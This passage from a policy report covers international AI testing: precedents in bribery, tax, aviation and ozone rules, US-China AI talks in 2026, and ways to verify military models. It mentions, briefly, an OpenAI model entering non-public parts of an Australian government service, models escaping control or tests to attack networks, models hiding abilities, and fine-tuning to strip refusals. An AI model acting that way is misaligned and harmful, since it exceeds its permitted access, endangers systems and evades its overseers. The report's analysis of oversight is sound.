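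This objection is also stronger against a review before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. Developers increasingly use their own models for research, so waiting to use one model would slow work on the next, and those delays could add up. The dangers of internal use might still justify such a review, but it would shrink the United States' lead more than a release review of the same length.

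A narrow lead makes each day of delay more harmful and leaves defenders less time. If untested models caught up, American tests would give almost no warning of what those models could do, and most people refused by the tested models could get the same help elsewhere. Testing would then be worthwhile mainly for preventing accidents.

Easy substitution also weakens the case for testing less capable models. If anyone can download a model that is as good at hacking, delaying an American one does little to stop hackers. Lawmakers could exempt American models from the wait if their dangerous capabilities don't exceed those of freely available models, and keep the full review for the rest. The exemption would cover more models as open-weight models improved, so testers would have to examine the best foreign releases regularly to know where to set the limit.

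## How national rules became international ones in bribery, tax, aviation and ozone

A national testing rule would protect more people if other governments copied it. Governments have turned national rules into international ones before, including rules on bribery, bank secrecy, airline safety and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| National measure | International rule | Years between them | Who stayed outside |
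|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on bribing foreign officials, 1977 | Anti-bribery convention, 1997 | 20 | China, India |
| US reporting law for foreign banks, 2010 | Common reporting standard, 2014 | 4 | United States |
| US ratings of foreign aviation regulators, 1992 | Compulsory international audits, 1999 | 7 | Almost nobody |
| EU charge on airline emissions, 2008 | Global offsetting scheme, 2016 | 8 | China, India, Brazil and Russia, during the voluntary years |
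| US ban on most aerosols containing CFCs, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 | Nobody since 2009 |

The years run from the national measure to the international agreement. Putting the agreement into practice often took much longer.

### Bribery

In the mid-1970s, investigations after the Watergate scandal revealed that many American companies had bribed foreign officials. The aircraft maker Lockheed alone had paid out more than $100 million, some of it to the prime minister of Japan. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which prohibits such bribes by American companies and by foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) argues that legislators worried mainly about the Cold War, because the scandals made capitalism look corrupt.

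American exporters complained that they would lose contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. German and British companies could even deduct bribes from their taxes. In a 1981 government survey, more than 30 percent of respondents with foreign business said American companies had lost sales because of the law. Some companies lobbied for repeal, while others, most notably General Electric, wanted a treaty that would bind their competitors too.

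The US government had wanted a treaty on bribery from the start. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and U.S. Persons* recounts that a cabinet task force called for one in 1976, and that Congress acted alone only after other countries declined. Talks at the United Nations failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute about payments to South Africa's apartheid government. In trade negotiations, other governments wanted better access to the American market in return for a rule on bribery, and American negotiators refused.

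Governments finally reached an agreement at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. By the mid-1990s the World Bank had begun to treat corruption as an economic problem, and bribery scandals at home had put several European governments under pressure to act. Those governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997.

American officials barely enforced their own law before the 1997 treaty. They brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and 428 between 1997 and 2016. The average of the ten largest penalties rose from under $10 million to $484 million. Brewster argues that officials had held back because strict enforcement would have hurt only American companies and might have led Congress to repeal the law. They already had legal power over foreign companies listed in New York, but foreign governments defended those companies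 and seldom helped collect evidence. After 1997 those governments began to cooperate, and foreign companies received seven of the ten largest penalties. A 2002 law against accounting fraud also gave prosecutors new tools, so the treaty probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

The treaty had less effect on enforcement elsewhere. By the end of 2024, 16 of its 46 parties had reported no penalties for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). The parties review one another's performance, and the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains that a country cannot veto the findings about itself. But if a country ignores the findings, the group can do little more than criticise it publicly and send a delegation. China and India never joined. The OECD's *Participation Plan* (2025) lists both as invitees to individual meetings, a status they have had since 2013.

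In February 2025, President Trump halted most new FCPA investigations for 180 days. The White House's *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025) revived the old complaint about competitiveness, arguing that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. Enforcement fell that year, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*, but it did not stop. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former aircraft maintenance sales manager pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials.

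An American testing law that applied only to American developers might follow the same course. The developers would have a reason to lobby for equal tests abroad, but until they succeeded, officials would be tempted to enforce the law leniently, and that temptation might return even after a treaty.

### Tax

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 put pressure on foreign companies from the beginning. Congress wanted to find Americans who hid money abroad, so it required foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority. Noked explains in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* that if a bank does not comply, American payers must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to it.

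The 30 percent comes out of the whole payment, not just the bank's profit. Suppose a bank receives $100 million a year in interest from American investments and keeps $5 million as profit. If it refused to report, it would lose $30 million, six times its profit. According to Hakelberg's *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020), few international banks could escape by leaving the American market, because they need dollars and American payment systems even for business elsewhere.

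Many of these banks could not report their customers without breaking secrecy laws at home, so they lobbied their own governments to change those laws. The United States eventually reached agreements with 112 governments.

The agreements then led to wider cooperation, partly by accident. Austria and Luxembourg had long refused to exchange bank data automatically with the rest of the EU. But in 2010 they had accepted an EU directive under which any member that offered closer cooperation to an outside country had to offer it to other members too. Once they negotiated with the United States, they could no longer easily refuse Germany or France. Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, told his country in 2013 that "the Americans do not leave us a choice".

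Swiss bankers also changed their minds. They had to build a reporting system for the Americans anyway, and a single worldwide standard would be cheaper than a different arrangement with each country. The OECD produced that standard in 2014, modelled on the American agreements. By the end of that year, 93 jurisdictions had committed to it, according to International Tax Review's *How tax transparency went global*. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025) lists 129, including China.

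Countries that join receive information about their own taxpayers' foreign accounts, which has attracted developing countries that nobody had asked to take part. Members can also withhold this information from one another as a mild penalty. A country with serious weaknesses in its data security must fix them to keep receiving information, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*.

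The United States itself has not joined. Knobel's *The US can be blacklisted under the OECD's new rules* quotes a 2018 progress report as saying that every jurisdiction asked to commit had done so "except the United States". American banks report much less about their foreign customers than foreign banks must report about Americans, and Hakelberg attributes this largely to the banks' lobbying. Foreigners can still hide money in trusts in states such as Nevada and South Dakota. Hakelberg and Max Schaub found that foreign-owned assets in tax havens fell after the American threat, while foreign deposits in the United States grew faster than average.

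The EU considered listing the United States as an uncooperative tax jurisdiction in 2019 but let its June deadline pass without doing so. A German tax official told Hakelberg that the Americans had "sharper swords", meaning they controlled a capital market that European banks needed more than American banks needed Germany's. The EU's position was also weaker because its members must agree unanimously on tax. Unanimity would be less of a problem with AI, since the Commission can already restrict a model on behalf of the whole bloc.

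FATCA is the case most like market-access leverage over AI developers. The United States threatened companies, and the companies persuaded their governments to let them comply. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers might likewise ask Beijing for permission to take a test. But bank secrecy was profitable for Austria and Luxembourg, not a military asset, and neither country could do much to retaliate against the United States.

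If the United States required tests of foreign models but kept its review of American ones voluntary, other governments could reasonably conclude that it was protecting its own industry again.

### Aviation safety

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to check how well foreign governments supervised their airlines. It assesses each country's aviation authority, not its individual airlines. The FAA places countries that meet international standards for safety oversight in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. It has published the results since 1994.

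Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. A downgrade to Category 2 therefore puts pressure on a government through its airlines. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The country was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), which also lists China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2.

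The ratings caused less resentment than they might have because the FAA was asking foreign governments to meet international standards they had already accepted, not American ones. The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency set up under the Chicago Convention of 1944.

The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites the 90 percent of rated countries in Category 1 that year as evidence that the programme works. This evidence is fairly weak, because some countries would have improved anyway. The programme also covers only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats jointly with an American airline.

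ICAO filled much of that gap. It began voluntary audits in the mid-1990s and made them compulsory for all its members in 1999, so inspectors now also visit countries with no flights to America. ICAO cannot ground an airline that fails to meet its standards, but countries with valuable markets can, and the EU has published its own list of banned airlines since 2006.

Amodei's plan for AI borrows from the way the FAA approves American aircraft, but the FAA's ratings of foreign aviation authorities are a more useful precedent for dealing with other countries. A government could rate foreign testing bodies and admit models that a competent body had examined. The Chicago Convention already requires members to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. Such mutual recognition depends on an agreed minimum, and governments do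 not yet agree even on which dangers an AI test should cover.

### Airline emissions

The EU had much less success when it tried to use access to its airports to limit carbon emissions. Under a 2008 law, every airline that used a European airport from 2012 had to hold permits for the carbon dioxide from the entire flight. On a flight from Los Angeles to London, that included emissions over California and the Atlantic. Foreign governments accused the EU of regulating their airspace. The EU's highest court disagreed in December 2011, reasoning that the law applied only when airlines chose to fly to or from Europe.

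The political dispute continued after the court's ruling. China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval and reportedly held up billions of dollars' worth of Airbus orders. Airbus and several European airlines then asked European leaders to find a compromise. The US Congress passed a law that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. President Obama signed it in November 2012, two weeks after the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents.

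Foreign airlines faced the same kind of conflict as banks had under FATCA, since one government demanded what another prohibited. Luxembourg and Switzerland resolved the banks' conflict by letting them comply. In the airlines' case, China and the United States were able to make the EU retreat because they could hurt European exporters. Foreign banks had asked their own governments to accept the American demand, while Airbus urged European leaders to soften the EU's.

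In 2016 ICAO's members adopted CORSIA, a global scheme under which airlines pay for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. They have to offset only the part of their international emissions above a baseline. The EU had wanted them to hold permits for every tonne. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and China, India, Brazil and Russia did not volunteer. The EU kept its stricter system for flights within Europe. Its threat to apply that system to flights in and out of Europe probably hastened the global scheme, since ICAO had been discussing aviation emissions since the 1990s with little result.

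A test of models offered to Americans would be easier to defend than the EU's charge for emissions over California, because it would concern a product sold in the United States. A condition on how a Chinese company trains its models or uses them in its own offices would provoke much the same objection as the EU's law did. Release tests miss training and internal use, so a country that used market access to regulate them would run a greater risk of retaliation.

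### Ozone

In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in aerosols, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosols containing them in 1978. American manufacturers opposed further limits that would apply only to them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits. It was developing substitutes that cost more than CFCs, and customers would have little reason to buy them while foreign competitors could still sell CFCs.

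In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from these countries. From 1993, members also could not export CFCs to them, or import from them refrigerators, car air conditioners and certain other products that contained CFCs.

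Without the trade ban, a country that stayed out and kept making CFCs would have won customers from every country that stopped. Hakelberg describes the same problem in tax, where the last remaining haven can expect to attract everyone else's hidden money. Under the ban, an outsider instead lost more trade each time another country joined.

A hypothetical country earns $500 million a year by exporting products that contain CFCs, and switching to substitutes would cost it $200 million a year. If treaty members buy 30 percent of those exports, staying out costs the country $150 million, so it does not join. If two more of its customers join and the members' share rises to 50 percent, staying out costs $250 million, so the country joins too. Its joining makes staying out more expensive for the next country.

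South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, the year before the ban on products took effect. The Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help them pay for the change, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the Protocol.

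The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from that of the money. The problem was also unusually manageable, with few producers, workable substitutes and growing evidence of damage. Still, the ban removed the main commercial reason to stay out, and members hardly had to use it.

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by closing its members' markets to all models from countries that refused to join. This would put pressure on governments as well as companies, but it would also punish developers who were willing to have their models tested. The Protocol reduced the same problem by exempting non-member countries that could show they followed its rules. An AI agreement could admit individual models that passed its tests, though governments would then have less reason to join.

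### Whether AI models meet the same conditions

In tax, aviation and ozone, something had to cross a border where the regulating country could stop it, such as a payment, an aircraft or a refrigerator. An online AI service with paying customers fits this description fairly well, but an open-weight model does not. Smugglers also brought in CFCs, especially in the 1990s, but they had to bring in each cylinder separately, whereas one downloaded copy of a model can supply any number of users.

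The rules also worked better where outsiders could see whether a country complied. Inspectors can examine an aviation authority's records. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned type had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Bribery is easier to hide. When a party to the OECD convention reports no penalties, the reason may be that its companies don't pay bribes or that its prosecutors don't pursue cases.

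AI models are easier for outsiders to check than bribes but harder than CFCs. Outsiders can test a released model, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3, but no instrument can detect a model kept for internal use the way air samples can reveal a hidden CFC factory.

General Electric and DuPont supported equal rules abroad because domestic rules already limited them or soon might. American AI developers have less reason to lobby foreign governments while their own tests remain voluntary, so a binding law at home might do more for an international rule than diplomacy alone. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably support equal tests abroad, especially since Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than theirs and might be less likely to pass some tests. That would also give Beijing a reason to distrust the proposal. Chinese developers might come to support it for the same reason the Swiss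 bankers did, if they otherwise had to prepare for separate tests in Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

Countries that joined an international rule also got benefits, such as tax information, new air routes or money for new factories. For AI, the benefits could be a certificate that several countries accept, early warning of dangerous capabilities, or access to models that a developer restricts. These would appeal most to countries that import their AI. China has strong models of its own and would probably want something harder to get, such as chips.

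The dispute over airline emissions suggests a further condition, that the other side cannot easily retaliate. China responded to the American Affiliates Rule in 2025 with controls on rare earths and could do so again. The United States could put similar pressure on the EU. A testing rule is therefore most likely to spread first among countries that depend on the American or European market and have few ways to retaliate.

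Even the four years between FATCA and the OECD standard would be a long time in AI, where the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list, and the decision binds every member without a new treaty. An AI agreement could allow tests and thresholds to be updated in the same way. Governments might hesitate to sign it, though, because a majority could later impose a test they disliked.

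### Leaving the armed forces out

Governments found these rules easier to accept because the rules exempted much of what governments themselves do. The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft but not state aircraft, which Article 3 defines as those used in military, customs and police services, so ICAO's auditors do not examine how an air force maintains its fighters. FATCA exempts foreign governments and central banks from its withholding tax. The Montreal Protocol has no general military exemption, but it limits the production and trade of chemicals more than their use. Armed forces could therefore keep using stockpiled and recycled halon, a gas that damages ozone, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft.

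The bribery convention covers arms companies, but governments have sometimes protected them. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. BAE later pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements, among other charges, and paid a $400 million fine.

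The Chicago Convention places some limits on state aircraft. They may not fly over another country without its permission, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate state aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members adopted an amendment in 1984 requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It came into force in 1998. Governments accepted this limit on their air forces without agreeing to inspections of military aircraft.

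A similar exclusion would probably make an AI agreement easier to sign, but it would leave more of the danger uncovered than it does in aviation. A badly maintained fighter mostly endangers its own crew, while a military AI model that escaped its operators' control could damage civilian networks in other countries. The same AI model can also serve both an army and the public, whereas fighters and airliners are different machines. Governments could exempt military models from testing and still promise to keep them off civilian networks, but if a government broke that promise, its victims might have trouble proving where the attack came from.

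## Efforts to agree on AI testing between countries

Governments can align their AI testing in four ways: copying another country's rule, developing test methods jointly, accepting other countries' test results as their own (mutual recognition), or signing a binding treaty and letting others verify that they comply. By early December 2026, several countries had borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and some governments had tested models together. But no government had agreed to accept another's results for frontier models, and no treaty required testing them.

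### Copying another country's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in several ways. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and large foreign providers need a representative in Korea. But the law does not prescribe tests for particular dangerous capabilities. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer would hardly notice, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

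Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier. Neither measure sets up government testing of frontier models.

Laws modeled on another jurisdiction's can also come to differ from the original. Korea's duties for high-impact uses have already begun, while the EU has postponed its own for high-risk systems. A company that sells the same hiring software in both places therefore has obligations in Korea that it does not yet have in the EU. Satisfying one regulator also does not satisfy the other unless the two governments agree that it should.

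### Testing together

In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched a network of national AI safety institutes. A year later they dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 but does not belong to the network.

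Members have run several joint exercises, first on one of Meta's Llama models and later on AI agents. They learned early on that small differences in method can change a result. For example, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts in the British and American assessment. If its true chance of success is 10 percent, an institute that allows one attempt will usually report that the model failed, while one that allows ten will see at least one success about 65 percent of the time. The two could publish opposite findings about the same model even if both did their work properly.

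The K3 assessment is the most useful result of this cooperation so far, because two governments published a joint finding about a Chinese model before its weights were released. Joint testing of American models depends on the US government's goodwill, as British testers found in June when they lost access to Anthropic's models.

Accepting another government's test results is a much bigger step. The EU's AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this does not extend to frontier models, which developers evaluate themselves. The Common Criteria, used to certify computer security products such as firewalls, are a closer precedent. More than 30 countries accept one another's certificates, but only up to a modest level of scrutiny, beyond which each government can insist on its own examination. An AI agreement might have a similar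 limit, with governments accepting a partner's routine tests and repeating the ones that use classified information.

Mutual recognition raises a problem for frontier AI that it does not raise for firewalls. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the United States would largely be certifying its own exports. An importing country might reasonably want its own testers to take part in the testing.

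### Summits and the United Nations

The AI summits have attracted many countries because they require little of them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which is voluntary and requires no tests.

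In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. Neither tests models, and their mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States and one other country voting against.

In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Amodei wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared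 reporting of incidents.

In July 2026, China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments that import AI probably share this worry, and a testing rule that a few rich countries wrote by themselves would not ease it.

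The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the countries that ratify it. They must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they choose their own methods and no inspectors visit them.

### The American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

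*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Relations over AI then got worse. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

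On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because the dialogue is part of trade consultations, the treasury secretary speaks for the United States. The people in charge are therefore specialists in tariffs and would need testers from bodies such as CAISI for anything technical.

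Xi visited Washington that week. On the morning of September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said China wanted the same. Hours later Xi stood next to Trump and said that AI should always remain under human control. According to China's account of the talks, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

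The US and Chinese governments announced on September 26 that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

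Testing entered the public agenda on November 10, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention testing (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Beijing may have agreed to discuss it without saying so publicly, or the United States may only have hoped to discuss it.

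Even if China agreed, exchanging testing practices would not oblige anyone to test a model. American officials could explain how many attempts they allow, or how they check whether a model is hiding an ability, without revealing what any particular model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges of this kind, according to EconoTimes. Some methods would still be too sensitive to share, because instructions for drawing a dangerous skill out of a model would also help someone who wants to use that skill.

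### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the United States had announced its new restrictions on rented chips. China's account of the meeting, published in Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has one sentence on AI safety, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention testing. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

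Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not launch a major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting contains only the general phrase about human control.

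Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have served as the November round. The published results contain no test method, list of dangers or date for the next exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

China has been silent about testing, but its leadership may still be concerned about AI's risks. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk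 in an outlet this authoritative.

Beijing also gains by looking responsible while Trump rejects regulation, so some of its public concern may be diplomacy. The Qiushi essay is better evidence of real concern than a summit speech because the journal's main readers are party officials, who take their cues from it, but the essay doesn't commit the government to anything. On the American side, by contrast, Bessent proposed talks about testing even though Trump, whom he represents, opposes making tests compulsory. The United States is unlikely to persuade China to accept a binding rule that it has not accepted itself.

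### Three designs for a wider agreement

Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. It is meant to grow over time. A country that needed computing power would have a reason to join and accept the coalition's safety rules. The plan does not require China's consent, and Amodei would not want to wait for it. According to Lim and Kok, he wrote in September that everyone, including Americans, would be in serious danger if China moved ahead in AI.

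The offer is most attractive to countries that have money for data centres but no chip industry. Some of the richest of these, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. If the coalition turned them away, they would go to Chinese suppliers, but admitting them would make the coalition harder to defend as democratic.

China has already objected to a smaller agreement, on AI supply chains, which the United States signed with nine countries in November. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). If China refused, the coalition would try to stay ahead, which might be sensible but would leave China's unreleased models untested.

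MacCarthy's plan for testing open-weight models before they are hosted relies on a neutral standards body, and Just Security suggests an international agency that China would help to build. China would be more likely to participate in such an agency than to cooperate with a coalition that excludes it. The agency could also examine some models from countries whose governments refused to cooperate, by downloading the weights or paying for access like any other customer.

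The testing agency would need the developer's help to test a model before release, when nobody outside the developer could use it. Both governments would also have to trust the agency's staff. Any copies of unreleased weights that the agency kept would be a target for intelligence services. The agency could reduce that risk by sending testers to work on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch them and prepare the model for their questions.

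*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed the most ambitious of the three plans, an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a government had adopted minimum standards for AI and was enforcing them, much as aviation auditors check how governments supervise airlines. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that failed the audit. They could also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

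This would put pressure on some developers that a ban on selling models cannot influence. A self-funded laboratory may have no customers abroad, but manufacturers in its country do. If the government failed the audit for letting the laboratory ignore the rules, car makers and electronics companies would lose sales and want the government to act.

The plan's broad reach gives it force but also makes it hard to use against China. Companies now use AI to design, make and ship so many things that a ban on goods made with AI could cover most manufactured products. China sold the United States about $440 billion of goods in 2024. In 2026 Trump and Xi needed several meetings to make progress on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the details were still unsettled in November. The two governments would be very unlikely to risk most of their trade over an audit, especially as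 China could again restrict rare earth exports.

A more immediate problem is that the United States has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models, so it might well fail the audit itself. Other countries would then have to ban American goods or admit that the rule did not apply to everyone.

| Who refuses | Amodei's coalition | A neutral testing agency | Certification of countries |
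|---|---|---|---|
| A country that imports its AI | It goes without the coalition's chips | Little changes, since it has no frontier models to submit | Its exporters lose markets |
| China | It relies on its own chips, and its unreleased models stay untested | Its uncertified models lose some foreign hosts | It loses trade but can retaliate |
| The United States | The coalition has few chips to share | The agency sees few unreleased American models | Members must ban American goods or make an exception |
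| An army | It would probably be the last in its country to go short of chips | It submits nothing | The plan covers only civilian AI |

All three proposals would be badly weakened if the United States refused to take part, and two of them need at least some Chinese cooperation to work well. Amodei's coalition is the easiest to start because it doesn't need China's cooperation. But it also gives China the least incentive to join later, unless members are willing to offer chips to a country they have treated as an adversary.

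### What inspectors would have to verify in a military programme

If the two governments agreed to test military models, each would want proof that the other was not training a model in secret, that inspectors were testing the model the army actually used, and that nobody changed it after the test.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check for secret training. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check the record against the fingerprints. Governments would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

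Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips took part in a forbidden training run, and inspectors examined n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A country with a million declared chips might secretly use 20,000 of them, or 2 percent. Inspectors who examined 200 chips would have about a 98 percent chance of detecting this, provided the chips' records were reliable. If the army kept the 20,000 chips in an undeclared building, the chance would be zero. The method therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, which is hardest for a military programme and gets harder as China makes more of its own chips.

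After finding a training run, inspectors would still have to test the model. That would mean learning what it could do, and an army would be reluctant to show a rival how good its model was at breaking into networks. The problem is easier in nuclear arms control, because inspectors can count missiles without learning how the warheads work. AI testing has no obvious equivalent. The two sides might build a sealed computer that ran agreed tests and reported only whether the model had passed, but each would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

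Changes after the test would also be difficult to detect. Inspectors could fingerprint the approved weights and compare them with the version in use, but only if they had access to that version. Further training to remove a model's refusals takes far less computing power than the original run, so a search for large training runs might not find it. An army could also give the model new tools, such as direct control of a drone, without changing the weights.

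Bessent's announcement about human involvement raises the same problem in a simpler form. After a missile strike, the other side could not tell whether an officer had considered the decision for an hour or approved it in two seconds. Nobody has published a definition of a "major" military action either. The promise may still be useful if both armies write it into their orders and training, but each government would have to trust the other to keep it.

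The governments show little interest in outside inspection. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the day of the bilateral talks. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) includes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. In a passage aimed at the International Criminal Court, the three leaders call "the principle of state consent" a matter of paramount importance. That passage concerns courts, but leaders who hold this view are also unlikely to welcome inspectors in their military laboratories.

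### Why alerts are easier to agree than tests

An alert system requires much less of countries than testing does. The country that sends the message decides what to put in it, and nobody has to open a laboratory or hand over a model. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need to trust each other first, but only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities.

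The United States and China also have a strong common interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the American government was responsible. A quick message could prevent retaliation, and the United States would want to send it even if it regarded China as an enemy. Testing a model, by contrast, puts most of the burden on the country that owns it and gives its rival useful information.

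The alerts may still work badly. The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the recipient should do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

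A government also cannot report an incident it has not heard about. OpenAI and Anthropic took days or weeks to discover what their own models had done in the summer of 2026. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing. A law requiring developers to report such incidents to their own government within hours would probably improve the channel more than another summit would.

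Countries other than the United States and China also need warnings. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia. Altman's proposal for shared reporting would cover such cases if enough countries joined.

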